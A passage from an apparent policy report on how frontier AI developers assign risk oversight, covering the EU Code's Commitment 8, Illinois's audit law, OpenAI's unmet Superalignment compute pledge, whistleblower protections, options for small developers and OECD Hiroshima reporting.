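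The simplest step for these companies would be to add frontier risk to the work of the auditors they already employ. These auditors know how to trace a decision through a company's records and can already report to the board. They would need technical help, but the companies would not need a new department. OpenAI is not listed, so it would create an internal audit function only by choice or to meet the Code.

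### Illinois makes outside audits compulsory

Illinois has gone further than any stock exchange. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Most of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

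California and New York passed similar laws earlier, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither requires annual audits by independent third parties. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the three states' shared approach as the basis for a de facto national standard. It is less clear whether OpenAI also wants the Illinois audits to become standard.

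DLA Piper (2026) describes the new audits as third-party audits of AI models, while Wilson Sonsini (2026) writes that auditors will assess developers' compliance. The second description seems closer to the law, and it makes the audits narrower than the phrase "safety audit" suggests. Developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it, so an auditor who checks compliance would measure the company largely against promises it wrote itself. A company that promises little will find the audit easy to pass, which gives companies a reason to promise less when they revise their frameworks.

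The audits could still help check whether people in internal roles do their jobs. According to LegiScan's summary, *IL SB0315* (2026), the bill requires the framework to address internal governance, outside evaluations and risks from the company's own use of its models. If a framework assigns a risk officer to review each release, the auditor can ask for the reviews. The bill also sets rules on the auditor's access and on publishing results, so outsiders may learn whether the officer did the reviews. The EU Code has no comparable yearly check by an outside auditor.

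The six companies that signed the White House accord voluntarily agreed to outside audits, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged to embed outside evaluators. An evaluator working inside a developer could see how staff behave between formal tests and would not depend on the developer for a career. But after months alongside a research team, the evaluator could come to sympathize with its deadlines. Whether embedding works as a check will depend on who selects the evaluators, what they are allowed to see, and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes.

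### Auditors, expertise and release dates

Outside auditors are usually more independent than employees, but the company normally chooses and pays them, so a firm that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Internal auditors depend on the company for their whole income. A board committee that appoints both and hears from them without management present would reduce this pressure on both. If the internal and outside auditors reached different conclusions, directors would know where to ask questions.

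Expertise is harder to arrange, because few people can judge whether a test has brought out a model's full ability, and developers want to hire them. But this shortage mainly affects audits of models. An experienced bank auditor who knows no biology could establish whether the risk officer saw the results in time, whether he objected, and who overruled him. Gomez and colleagues rate audits of governance as the cheapest kind and the least disruptive to releases. A lack of specialists is therefore a poor reason for a company to have no internal audit.

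The most serious practical objection is that audits are slow. A yearly audit would come too late for most major releases, and even a rapid review of six to eight weeks would take roughly half the time between releases. If auditors had to approve each model, they would either delay releases considerably or do superficial work to keep up. They would also become part of the decision they are supposed to examine afterwards.

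It makes more sense for auditors to examine the rules that govern every release and leave the testing of each model to evaluators. In the invented case, an audit in March could have found that the framework did not specify how many attempts the model should get at each question. The company could then have set the number before June, while nobody knew which choice would favour the launch. An audit could also have found that launch preparations continued by default while a dispute awaited the chief executive's decision. Both findings would have remained useful for later models, however quickly those models followed.

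Auditors cannot make a company act on their findings. Under the Code they report to the board, which can leave a fault uncorrected for years. Good auditors repeat in each new report any old findings that management has not dealt with, so if the directors do nothing, there is a record that they knew.

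## Resources, risk culture and channels for dissent

Measures 8.2 and 8.3 of the EU Code cover two things that people in these roles need, which are resources and colleagues who are willing to report problems. A risk officer can do little without evaluators, and an auditor can do little if staff are afraid to talk to them.

### People, money, information and computing power

Measure 8.2 requires a company's management body to oversee the allocation of resources to everyone with a responsibility under Measure 8.1. The resources must be appropriate for the systemic risks from the company's models. Samwald and colleagues list four kinds: staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power. The measure is firmer than the Seoul pledge of "sufficient resources" because it makes the management body responsible for overseeing the allocation. But it sets no minimum and does not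 require companies to publish figures.

The Code also lets a management body oversee the allocation of resources, and that body includes the executives who run the company. A chief executive who refuses the risk officer's request for staff could therefore be the person overseeing that decision. Risk owners must also receive resources, and a risk owner such as a head of research already controls a lot of computing power. A company could therefore report a large total for people with risk duties while the executive who challenges her had almost nothing. A team that does long-term safety research might have no responsibility under Measure 8.1, and Measure 8.2 would then not protect its budget.

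### Why computing power is on the list

Evaluators need chips to run the model they are testing. Asking it 50 short questions takes little computing time, but some tests give it tasks that take hours, and evaluators may repeat them many times to bring out the model's full ability. The research teams want the same chips to train the next model.

Safeguards also use computing power. In August, OpenAI put the compute overhead of its new safety monitoring at about 20% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If monitoring the work of 100 chips takes another 20, one chip in six is doing safety work.

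*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Extra computing power for safety must come from one of the other two uses. Taking it from customers reduces their service immediately. Taking it from capability research delays better models, which hurts customers later but gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives. If customers would gain a lot from better models, taking computing power from them does less harm than delaying those models.

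In the model's baseline case, moving computing power from customers to safety early on cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. These figures depend on assumptions about how much safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured. The model is more useful for showing who has to give up computing power. Extra chips for the risk officer must come from capability research, which is the head of research's responsibility, or from customers, who are the head of product's. Both heads are risk owners under the Code, but neither is well placed to decide how many chips the risk officer should have, because one of them has to give up whatever he gains.

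### OpenAI's promise of a fifth

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team.

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had resigned. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, Kahn (2024) cited about six people familiar with the team's work who said it had never received anything close to the promised 20%. OpenAI reassessed the team's computing budget every quarter, and leaders routinely refused its requests for more between those reviews. The vice-president of research told the team about the refusals, and the sources said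 the chief technology officer was among those involved in the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

The team of about 25 published a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing power kept it from pursuing its more ambitious ideas. Leike wrote after resigning that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Most of the sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, and then lost his influence when Altman returned. Another source said the team had been short of computing power from the start.

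The newsletter Tech Brew reports that a later investigation by The New Yorker found the team got only about 1–2% of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware.

OpenAI never explained how it would count the 20%, so even this figure does not prove that the company broke its promise. One of Kahn's sources described several possible readings. The table compares them with the reported share, assuming that all use the same base.

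| Reading of the promise | Share due in the first year | Would 1–2% be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in each of four years | 20% | No |
| 5% in each of four years | 5% | No |
| Very little for three years, most of it in the fourth | 1–2% | Yes |

On the last reading, OpenAI was on schedule when it closed the team. The announcement also didn't promise the computing power to a particular team. OpenAI promised it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted work elsewhere in the company. The promise was for a fifth of the computing power secured by July 2023, which would become a smaller share of the total as the company grew. If OpenAI's total doubled every year, that fifth would be only a fortieth of the total three years later.

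Outsiders could not check any of this, and insiders were afraid to speak publicly. Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back former employees' vested equity if they criticised the company or acknowledged that the clause existed. Altman said that he had not known about the clause, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was correcting its paperwork.

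Measure 8.2 would have helped only in part. The AI Office could have asked who oversaw the quarterly budget and why the company refused the team's requests, but it could not have enforced the 20%, which was OpenAI's own figure. In Gan's simulations, committing early has little downside unless safety work also speeds up capability research. At least for constant shares, this weakens the objection a company might reasonably make to fixing a share before it knows which safety research will work.

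### Figures that outsiders could check

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that safety work used 6% of its computing power for research and development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that the estimate covered a single week, 13–20 July. The figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 20%, which was a share of all the computing power OpenAI had secured. If research and development took half of Anthropic's total, safety work would have used about 3% of the whole.

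A figure from one week chosen by the company is weak evidence, but outsiders can compare it with later figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also describes plans for outside evaluators to work inside the company and monitor such numbers, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a more thorough method. Each company would log every job its chips run, with the hours, chip type, user and purpose. It would then publish the totals, weighted by chip type so that it could not count old hardware as equal to new. They designed the log to verify a slowdown in capability research, but it could also show how much compute a risk officer's team received.

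Someone still has to decide which jobs count as safety. A developer could label monitoring its commercial agents as safety work and reach a fifth without funding any new research. Dean and Larsen argue that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing power, the error could be as large as all the computing power a company like Anthropic uses for safety.

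### Seven signs of a healthy risk culture

Measure 8.3 requires signatories to promote a healthy risk culture and to ensure that people with risk duties take a "reasoned and balanced approach". Samwald and colleagues list seven indicators of such a culture, but only as examples, so a company could fail to meet one and still argue that it had complied with the measure.

| Indicator | What an outsider could verify |
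|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the safety framework to staff | That they sent the message, but not whether they meant it |
| Staff can challenge decisions about risk | Little without interviews or records of objections |
| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking | Bonus rules and reporting lines, if the company shows them |
| Anonymous surveys find that staff will raise concerns, know the channels and understand the framework | The results, if an outsider runs the survey or sees the raw answers |
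| Staff use internal reporting channels and the company acts on reports | The number of reports; whether the response was adequate requires the case files |
| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find | Publication, by anyone; the yearly notice, by asking staff |
| No retaliation against people who report systemic risks to authorities | Individual cases, usually after a dispute |

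A whistleblower policy published on a company's website is the easiest indicator to verify, but it is also among the least informative because it does not show whether a junior evaluator would dare to use it.

The number of reports made through a company's reporting channel can mislead, because a year with none may mean that the company had no problems or that its staff were too frightened to report them. An auditor could tell these apart by starting from a known incident and asking who had noticed the fault beforehand and whether they told anyone. In a survey of a small team, such as one of 25 researchers, a few details about someone's job and length of service may be enough to identify them.

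Leaders' public remarks are poor evidence of the tone they set on safety, and an employee would learn more from what happened to the last person who delayed a launch. When the Superalignment team closed, Altman and OpenAI's president wrote that the company had to "keep elevating" its safety work. Two years later, according to Tech Brew, Altman told The New Yorker that his "vibes" were a poor match for much of traditional AI safety.

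The ban on retaliation protects people who give information to "competent authorities", but it is unclear whether it also covers someone who publishes a warning. It does not mention employees who complain only to their managers, although worried employees usually do that first. The indicator on incentives and independence would have to cover them.

### What companies wrote about culture

Like the culture component of SaferAI's framework, the Code's list includes tone at the top, everyday attention to risk and protection for people who speak up. The Code adds incentives and staff surveys, which give an auditor more to examine. Stelling and colleagues scored companies' published policies on SaferAI's three elements.

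Companies scored lowest on everyday risk culture, with eight of the twelve receiving 10% or less. Nvidia led with 75%, for making attention to risk part of engineers' daily work, interviewing engineering teams about early warning signs and holding regular safety drills. Anthropic received 50%, largely for compulsory information security training, although this would not teach staff to question a biological weapons test. xAI also received 50%, partly because it might survey employees about future developments in AI.

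Anthropic and G42 scored 90% on speaking up, and Microsoft and xAI scored 75%. OpenAI scored only 25% because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but included no promise to protect people from retaliation. Anthropic let staff report violations of its policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer and promised that complaints about the officer could go to the board. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI's exit agreements had contained this kind of clause.

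The scores for tone show the limits of judging culture from documents. xAI earned 50% partly for writing that it "seriously considers safety and security", a statement any company can make.

### Legal protection for employees

California's Senate Bill 53, which also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, has since January 2026 protected some employees of frontier developers who report dangers or violations. As enacted, it covers people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The protection applies to reports made to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their manager or a colleague with power to investigate.

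Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and inform officers and directors of reports at least once a quarter. This gives a junior evaluator a route to the board, which neither Commitment 8 nor the White House accord guarantees. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

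Senate Bill 53 defines who is protected narrowly, which leaves out many people who might notice a problem. A product engineer who finds one may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking but is less suited to reports of a danger that breaks no law. Senate Bill 53 also does not list journalists among the people an employee may tell. It probably would not have protected a report about the Superalignment team's shortage of computing power, unless someone could link the shortage to a specific danger or a breach of the act.

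Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has extended the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, but workers may go straight to the authorities. An employer who dismisses someone after a report must show that it had another reason. The directive protects disclosures to the press only in limited cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. Under one of the Code's recitals, Measure 8.3 does not replace any of these duties.

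The AI Office opened its own encrypted channel in November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports, and officials can ask follow-up questions without learning who sent them. The channel could help the Commission learn of incidents directly, rather than from the press, as happened with some in 2026. But the directive takes effect through national laws in Europe, and most staff at American developers work in the United States. A researcher in San Francisco can use the channel, but might find it hard to invoke European law if her employer dismissed her, so anonymity may be her main protection.

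### The resignations of 2026

The best-known objections of 2026 came from employees who resigned. In September, Jacob Coxon publicly warned about increasingly powerful AI as he left Anthropic. Singh (2026) reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that Coxon blamed competition between developers for making safety harder to prioritise and called for coordination between companies and governments.

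David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in October. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes his public essay, in which he argues that companies are not nearly careful enough and that the remedy has to go deeper than "specific rules or new laws" and change their culture. His objection carries some weight because he wrote the reports that outsiders use to judge whether a release was safe.

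In the same week, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. According to thezvi, a frequent critic of the company, OpenAI felt "forced" to do so, which suggests that it saw a reason. The dismissals alone are not evidence of retaliation. To apply the Code's last indicator, an outsider would need to know what the three had reported, to whom, and what the company says they did wrong.

Reporting channels like Anthropic's and California's might not have helped Coxon or Robinson. Anthropic's channel is for violations of its policy, and California's law covers specific dangers and violations of the act. Coxon objected to the race between companies, which a compliance officer cannot stop, and Robinson thought the companies' whole approach was too careless. An employee who thinks her company's policy is bad has no violation to report. She needs to be able to challenge the policy openly. The Code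 lists open challenge as an indicator, but it is one of the hardest indicators for an outsider to verify.

Coxon did have an effect, though not through any internal channel. thezvi credits him with the tipping point after which more people in the industry said publicly what they had kept to themselves. thezvi also considers Anthropic's safety culture stronger than its rivals', especially among technical staff, but describes some employees as complacent because they trust the company's competence. These are impressions from conversations, but outsiders have few better ways to judge a company's culture without survey results or case files.

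## How small developers can separate the roles

A small developer has to fill the same roles as a large one with far fewer people. Its founders usually sit on the board, run the research and decide when to release a model. It has no audit department and often no lawyer.

Under the EU Code's full arrangement, a company needs a board committee, an executive who monitors risk without running research, and an auditor. If the executive has two evaluators and the auditor works alone, these four employees would be a tenth of a company of 40 but a thousandth of a company of 4,000.

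More money would solve only part of the problem. In a team of 20 researchers, nearly everyone has worked on the model, so hardly anyone can review it independently. Early employees often hold shares that could make them rich if a launch goes well, and anonymous reporting offers little protection when everybody knows who ran the test. A company of 40 does have the advantage of few management levels, since SaferAI worries that managers at each level hold back some bad news. Its leaders will probably hear about a worrying result, but there may be nobody who can stop them from ignoring it.

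### Which companies count as small

The Code gives lighter duties to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and small mid-cap companies (SMCs). To qualify, a company must be within a staff limit and at least one of two financial limits.

| Category | Staff | Annual turnover | Or balance sheet total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SME | Fewer than 250 | Up to €50 million | Up to €43 million |
| SMC, Commission definition of 2025 | Fewer than 750 | Up to €150 million | Up to €129 million |
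| SMC, provisional deal of June 2026 | Fewer than 1,000 | Up to €200 million | Up to €172 million |

The SME limits date from a 2003 recommendation, which the European Parliament (2026) cites in its report on rules for mid-caps. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on the definition of small mid-cap enterprises* (2025) added the small mid-cap (SMC) category, with limits three times as high. A&O Shearman's *EP reaches provisional agreement on simplified rules for small mid-cap companies* (2026) explains that lighter rules for SMCs are meant to prevent a "cliff-edge" increase in obligations when a firm outgrows SME status.

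The highest limits may not apply to AI developers. Regulation Tomorrow's *European Parliament announces agreement on simplified rules for small mid-cap companies* (2026) names two financial-market laws among those the June deal would change, and The Brussels Times' *EU deal to expand small business support to mid-sized firms* (2026) notes that the deal still needed formal approval. The Code dates from July 2025, two months after the Commission's recommendation, so a developer would be safer relying on the limit of 750.

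A company has to meet only one of the financial limits, so a developer with 200 staff, almost no revenue and €2 billion worth of chips is an SME. The EU also counts the staff and turnover of a controlling parent, so a 40-person subsidiary of Google would not qualify.

### What the Code relaxes

A larger company must give oversight to a committee or an independent body to gain the presumption of compliance. The Code allows an SME or SMC to assign it "primarily" to one member of the management body in its supervisory function, such as a single director. The other directors presumably keep some responsibility, but the Code does not specify how much, and it does not require the assigned director to come from outside the company. At an American company with a single board, a founder who is both chief executive and director could claim the role. The AI Office could object that he would be supervising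 himself, but the Code does not clearly forbid this.

In a small company, the executives who run research and products still own the risks, which adds no cost because they already do that work.

For support and monitoring, a small company needs at least one executive "tasked with" the job. The Code does not repeat its ban on running research or products for this executive, so the natural reading is that the head of research may monitor her own work. It also omits the statement that monitoring includes conducting risk assessments, so a small company could give the job to someone who only reads what the research team writes.

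The board takes the place of an audit function and "periodically assesses" the company's risk processes. The Code's example is approving the yearly assessment of the company's Safety and Security Framework. Management normally writes that assessment, so the directors may only be approving management's account of its own work.

Small companies may also put less detail in their Model Reports, "to the extent necessary to reflect size and capacity constraints". This saves work, but it leaves the AI Office with less information about the companies that have the fewest internal checks.

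The rules on resources, risk culture and serious incidents contain no such relief. A company of 40 people must report incidents by the same deadlines as Google, and it too must determine that the systemic risks are acceptable before release.

### An invented developer with 40 staff

Suppose two founders run a company as chief executive and chief scientist. They employ 22 researchers, eight product staff, four people in security and four in operations. The board consists of the founders and a partner at the venture capital fund that led the last funding round. The company has just trained a model using enough computing power that the AI Act presumes it poses systemic risk.

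| Role | Post | Remaining conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | The investor on the board | The fund gains if the model sells |
| Ownership of research risks | Chief scientist | Sits on the board that oversees her |
| Ownership of product risks | Head of product | Wants the launch to succeed |
| Operational responsibility | Lead engineers for training and for the public service | Report to the risk owners |
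| Support and monitoring | Head of security | Built some of the safeguards he monitors |
| Assurance | All three directors, who approve the yearly assessment | Two of them run the company |
| Release decision, which the Code gives to no role | Chief executive | Founder, director and large shareholder |

This arrangement separates the roles more than the Code requires of an SME, because the head of security runs neither research nor products. But suppose he objects to a release and the chief executive overrules him. He takes his objection to the investor, who agrees and asks the board to delay the release. The founders outvote the investor two to one. At the end of the year, the same three directors approve the chief scientist's assessment, which finds the company's processes adequate.

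The founders' majority is the most serious conflict because it affects both oversight and assurance. The next most serious is that the head of security has to borrow researchers from the chief scientist to repeat a test properly, because he has only three staff and none of them trains models.

### Four remedies and what they might cost

The number of working days in this table is an assumption for the invented company, with three major releases a year.

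| Remedy | What it adds | What it leaves unsolved | Days a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside director | A vote and access to company records | The founders may choose the director | 18 |
| Contracted auditor | A check on whether people followed the rules | Little skill at testing models | 20 |
| Rotating reviewer | A technical second opinion before each release | Colleagues take turns judging each other | 45 |
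| External advisory board | Expertise the company lacks | No power; sees only what the company shows it | 16 |

Adding one outside director would turn the founders' majority into a tie, which a founder might have the right to break. Adding two would give the outsiders three of the five votes. It would be cheaper for the founders to appoint one and abstain when the board approves the yearly assessment. They should pay this director at least partly in cash, because a director paid only in shares would have the same interest in a launch as the founders.

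The contracted auditor should report to that director. The three audits in Gomez and colleagues' sample plan would take seven days for every employee here, but an auditor who looked only at governance could trace a few release decisions in the 20 days assumed above. Several small developers could share an auditor, who would learn which faults are common in such companies. Each developer would worry about its secrets reaching a rival, however, and sharing testers might be easier to arrange. One of the Code's recitals recognises that sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure is efficient.

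Staff who take turns reviewing each other's models know the technology, but each has a reason to be lenient with a colleague who may review their model next. This conflict of interest matters less if the reviewers report to the head of security and the outside director receives their written comments.

An advisory board is the weakest of the four options if it only advises. But the Code lets a company of any size assign oversight to a suitable independent body, so the founders could make the advisers the official overseers and let them delay a release.

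The members of the Frontier AI Governance Board at G42, a much larger company, are quoted by METR as the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. Judging by their titles, none of them runs research or products, which makes the board a useful model for choosing reviewers. A company of 40 might have only one of these posts, but it could still choose reviewers who don't run research or products, for example by pairing the head of security with an outside lawyer.

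Writing the policy should take little work, but a small developer would still have to find people for the roles. During the drafting of the Code, the trade association ACT (2024) asked for templates and for proportionate rules tailored to SMEs, though its comments mainly concerned documentation. Developers can now freely copy METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is based mainly on the Code, but it contains placeholders and may not fully meet the Code's requirements.

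### What Cohere and Magic wrote

At Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, the chief executive delegates final authority over a product's safety to the chief scientist (Cohere, 2025). This takes the decision away from the person who usually has the most to do with investors and customers. But the company's "modeling function", presumably the group that builds the models, conducts the final evaluation. Version 1.0 of Cohere's framework, which appears to be the newest, mentions no board committee, auditor or separate risk executive to question the result.

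The standard for approval is also relative. Cohere considers a model ready if tests show it is not significantly worse than earlier versions. A new model could therefore be much better at helping someone plan a cyberattack and still pass, if its results on the tests Cohere runs were not significantly worse. The company left out thresholds for catastrophic capabilities because it considered research on those risks immature and preferred to focus on harms that people can measure or observe today.

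Customers may provide part of the missing check by testing a model before they use it. Banks and public bodies have good reasons to test carefully, but they will look mainly for harm to themselves. Some customers run Cohere's models on their own computers, where Cohere cannot see their data and relies on them to watch for misuse. The chief scientist's decision matters more in those cases, because Cohere may never learn that the decision was wrong.

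Since writing this framework, Cohere has announced both that it had raised $500 million and that it had a new chief AI officer, a post the framework does not mention. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a merger with Aleph Alpha, a German signatory of the Code, would create a company worth about $20 billion, though market value does not count towards the EU's limits. The $500 million alone would probably have put Cohere over the balance sheet limit for an SMC, but it could still have qualified if it had fewer than 750 staff and a turnover of no more than €150 million.

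Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, relies more on its board. Under its AGI Readiness Policy, as METR quoted it in December 2025, an appointed member of staff reports to the board every quarter on the models' test scores and the company's progress with the policy. Only the board can approve changes to the thresholds, with input from outside security and safety advisers. A company of 40 could easily copy both provisions, and requiring board approval makes it harder for engineers to raise a threshold that their own model is about to cross.

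But Magic's engineers run the tests themselves, and one of them could be the staff member who reports to the board. The policy also postpones most of the work until a model solves half the problems on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Magic must then build a full system of dangerous capability evaluations before it develops the model much further or releases it, regardless of how many people the company employs.

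### Whether headcount is a good measure of risk

The Code gives two reasons for lighter duties. One recital says small companies should have simpler ways to comply because of their size and capacity. Another says scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk. These reasons can conflict when a small company has a very dangerous model, because its limited capacity supports simpler compliance but the risk calls for more scrutiny.

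A well-funded team of 40 could afford to train a model that reaches the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. If a rented chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the training takes roughly 7 million chip-hours. A company with 5,000 such chips would finish in about two months and, at $2 per chip-hour, pay about $14 million, plus the cost of data and failed experiments.

The models regulators have in mind so far come mostly from large companies. The chairs who led the drafting gave OpenAI's o3 and an Anthropic Claude model as examples in their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Few small companies may need the lighter rules yet, but more will as computing becomes cheaper.

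The Code partly guards against misuse of these rules by applying the condition "as appropriate for the systemic risks" to the small-company versions too. The AI Office could argue that a lone director is not appropriate oversight for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The company would reply that the Code expressly allows one director, and that every company covered by the chapter has a model with systemic risk, so the relief would be meaningless if such a risk ruled it out. The sensible compromise is a sliding scale, where a small company whose model barely crosses the threshold could use the lighter version of each role, while one whose model rivals the best would need something closer to the full version.

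The opposing argument is that heavy duties favour incumbents, because a large company can spread the cost of a risk department over many products, while a small one might have to sell itself to a larger rival or give up training its own models. The full-size arrangement could be a burden. If the four employees described earlier cost $400,000 each, the total would be $1.6 million a year, about a ninth of the cost of the training run. The four remedies are much cheaper, since together they take about 100 days a year, which at $1,500 a day is roughly 1% of the cost of the run.

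Some scholars would give start-ups more formal oversight than the Code does. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, by Fan and Nguyen, discusses a mandatory board committee on security and safety at AI start-ups. The companies it examines include xAI, so its "start-ups" are not necessarily small. At the invented company, a two-person committee would make up most of the board and would have to include a founder.

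The lighter rules are also the same for every company below the SMC limit. A developer with 740 staff can surely spare an executive to monitor risk, yet it may use the same lighter version of that role as a company of 40. If it hires ten more people, it passes the limit and loses the relief for every role at once.

The Code's security commitment uses a better measure, the model's capability. It exempts any model, whoever made it, that is less capable than one anyone can download. Lighter rules on roles could also depend on capability, with a company's size affecting only the duties that require hiring, such as having an audit department. The bar on monitoring one's own research does not require hiring if the company has a second suitable executive, because it can assign the monitoring to that person.

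## Disclosing who is responsible

Outsiders can judge a developer's internal roles only from what the company discloses. The EU Code requires signatories to describe these roles to the AI Office, but not necessarily to the public. The public's other main sources are voluntary reports under the G7's Hiroshima framework and the safety frameworks that some American states require large developers to publish.

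### From a code of conduct to a questionnaire

The G7 started the Hiroshima AI Process at its summit in May 2023. Ministers adopted principles and a voluntary code of conduct that December, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Developers who follow the code take eleven actions, such as identifying risks and reporting publicly on their systems.

At first, nobody monitored whether companies followed it. In March 2024 the G7 promised to create a way to monitor this and gave the job to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that works mainly on economic policy. A pilot ran from 19 July to 6 September 2024 with 20 organisations from 10 countries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued report on the pilot phase of the application of Hiroshima Process*. The OECD opened the finished framework on 7 February 2025, in time for that month's AI summit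 in Paris.

An organisation fills in a questionnaire and the OECD publishes the answers in full. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that the organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but they do not check whether the answers are true. The organisation attests that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and the OECD does not endorse or certify the organisations it lists.

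The OECD can ask for supporting evidence in private. It can also remove an organisation from its list if the organisation goes more than a year without reporting or if its conduct does not match its report. The OECD does not check the substance of reports, so it would probably learn of a mismatch from a journalist or a former employee. Removal is also a mild penalty because participation is voluntary.

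### The questions about governance and incidents

The first version of the questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections. The fourth section, on governance and incidents, covered eight subjects:

- how the organisation has built AI risk management into its governance, and when it updates its policies;
- whether it trains relevant staff in those policies;
- whether it explains its risk management to users or the public;
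- whether it documents what it does about reported incidents;
- how it shares information about vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse;
- whether it tells other affected parties, or the public, about incidents with advanced AI systems;
- how it shares research and good practice on managing risk;
- whether it uses international standards for risk management and governance.

Only the first of these questions is directly about roles, and a company can answer it without naming anyone. No question in this section covers who owns a risk, who can stop a release or what the board is told. The questions on incidents cover records and communication, but not who leads the response. A developer could answer all eight truthfully even if its head of research were responsible for monitoring the risks from her own work.

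### Who took part

The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* counts 19 organisations that submitted reports between February and April 2025. Bogen and colleagues found 24 by late November, and *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the civil-society group CAIDP, gives 25 as of 4 May 2026. The OECD also gives 25 as the first-round total, but its main analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), covered only the 20 reports available at the time. Participation had therefore almost stopped growing before the OECD revised the framework.

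Bogen and colleagues list 24 participating organisations, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI but not Meta or xAI. Most of the others do not train frontier models. They include telecoms operators, consultancies and a South Korean school. The school's report is 14 pages long, which is longer than Anthropic's.

### What four developers wrote

The table compares what four frontier developers wrote in 2025 about governance and incidents.

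| Company | Length of full report | Bodies described | Powers stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10 pages | None; refers readers to its Responsible Scaling Policy | None |
| Google | 28 pages | Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council | Reviews safety assessments; its decisions "inform releases" |
| OpenAI | 30 pages | A group of senior leaders; the board's Safety and Security Committee; a Deployment Safety Board shared with Microsoft | The group recommends, the committee oversees, and the shared board reviews some launches |
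| Microsoft | 60 pages | Include a Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies team | Reviews high-risk uses of AI and sets requirements for them |

OpenAI gives the clearest account of its oversight hierarchy. According to its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), senior leaders from across the company review a model's safety tests and safeguards before launch and advise management. The governance answers leave out who in management then decides and which launches go to the board shared with Microsoft. They also omit the Safety and Security Committee's power to delay a release, which OpenAI had announced seven months earlier and which would have reflected well on the company.

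Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI says it enters identified risks in a register or similar system and assigns them to "accountable owners". It also mentions internal audits of incident records, although Stelling and colleagues gave its safety framework 0% for internal audit. Both can be right, because the audits in the report appear to support information security certificates and may not cover tests for biological weapons risk. An outsider would need to read both documents to notice this.

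Google (2025) describes a council that comments on early safety assessments and later reviews data on the finished model. But the word "inform" could mean that the council can block a release, or that it writes a memo product leaders can ignore. The governance answers do not mention Google's board. Google DeepMind's later safety framework no longer names any council, so readers of both documents cannot tell whether the council described in 2025 still reviews models.

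Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) mostly directs readers to the company's Transparency Hub. On governance, Anthropic states that it is a public benefit corporation and that all staff learn about the Responsible Scaling Policy when they join, but it does not mention the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This approach is defensible because the policy was much more detailed than any questionnaire answer, and a single page that the company keeps current is better than several copies that contradict each other. But Anthropic can change its hub at any time, so the OECD's copy of the report does not preserve what the company claimed in April 2025.

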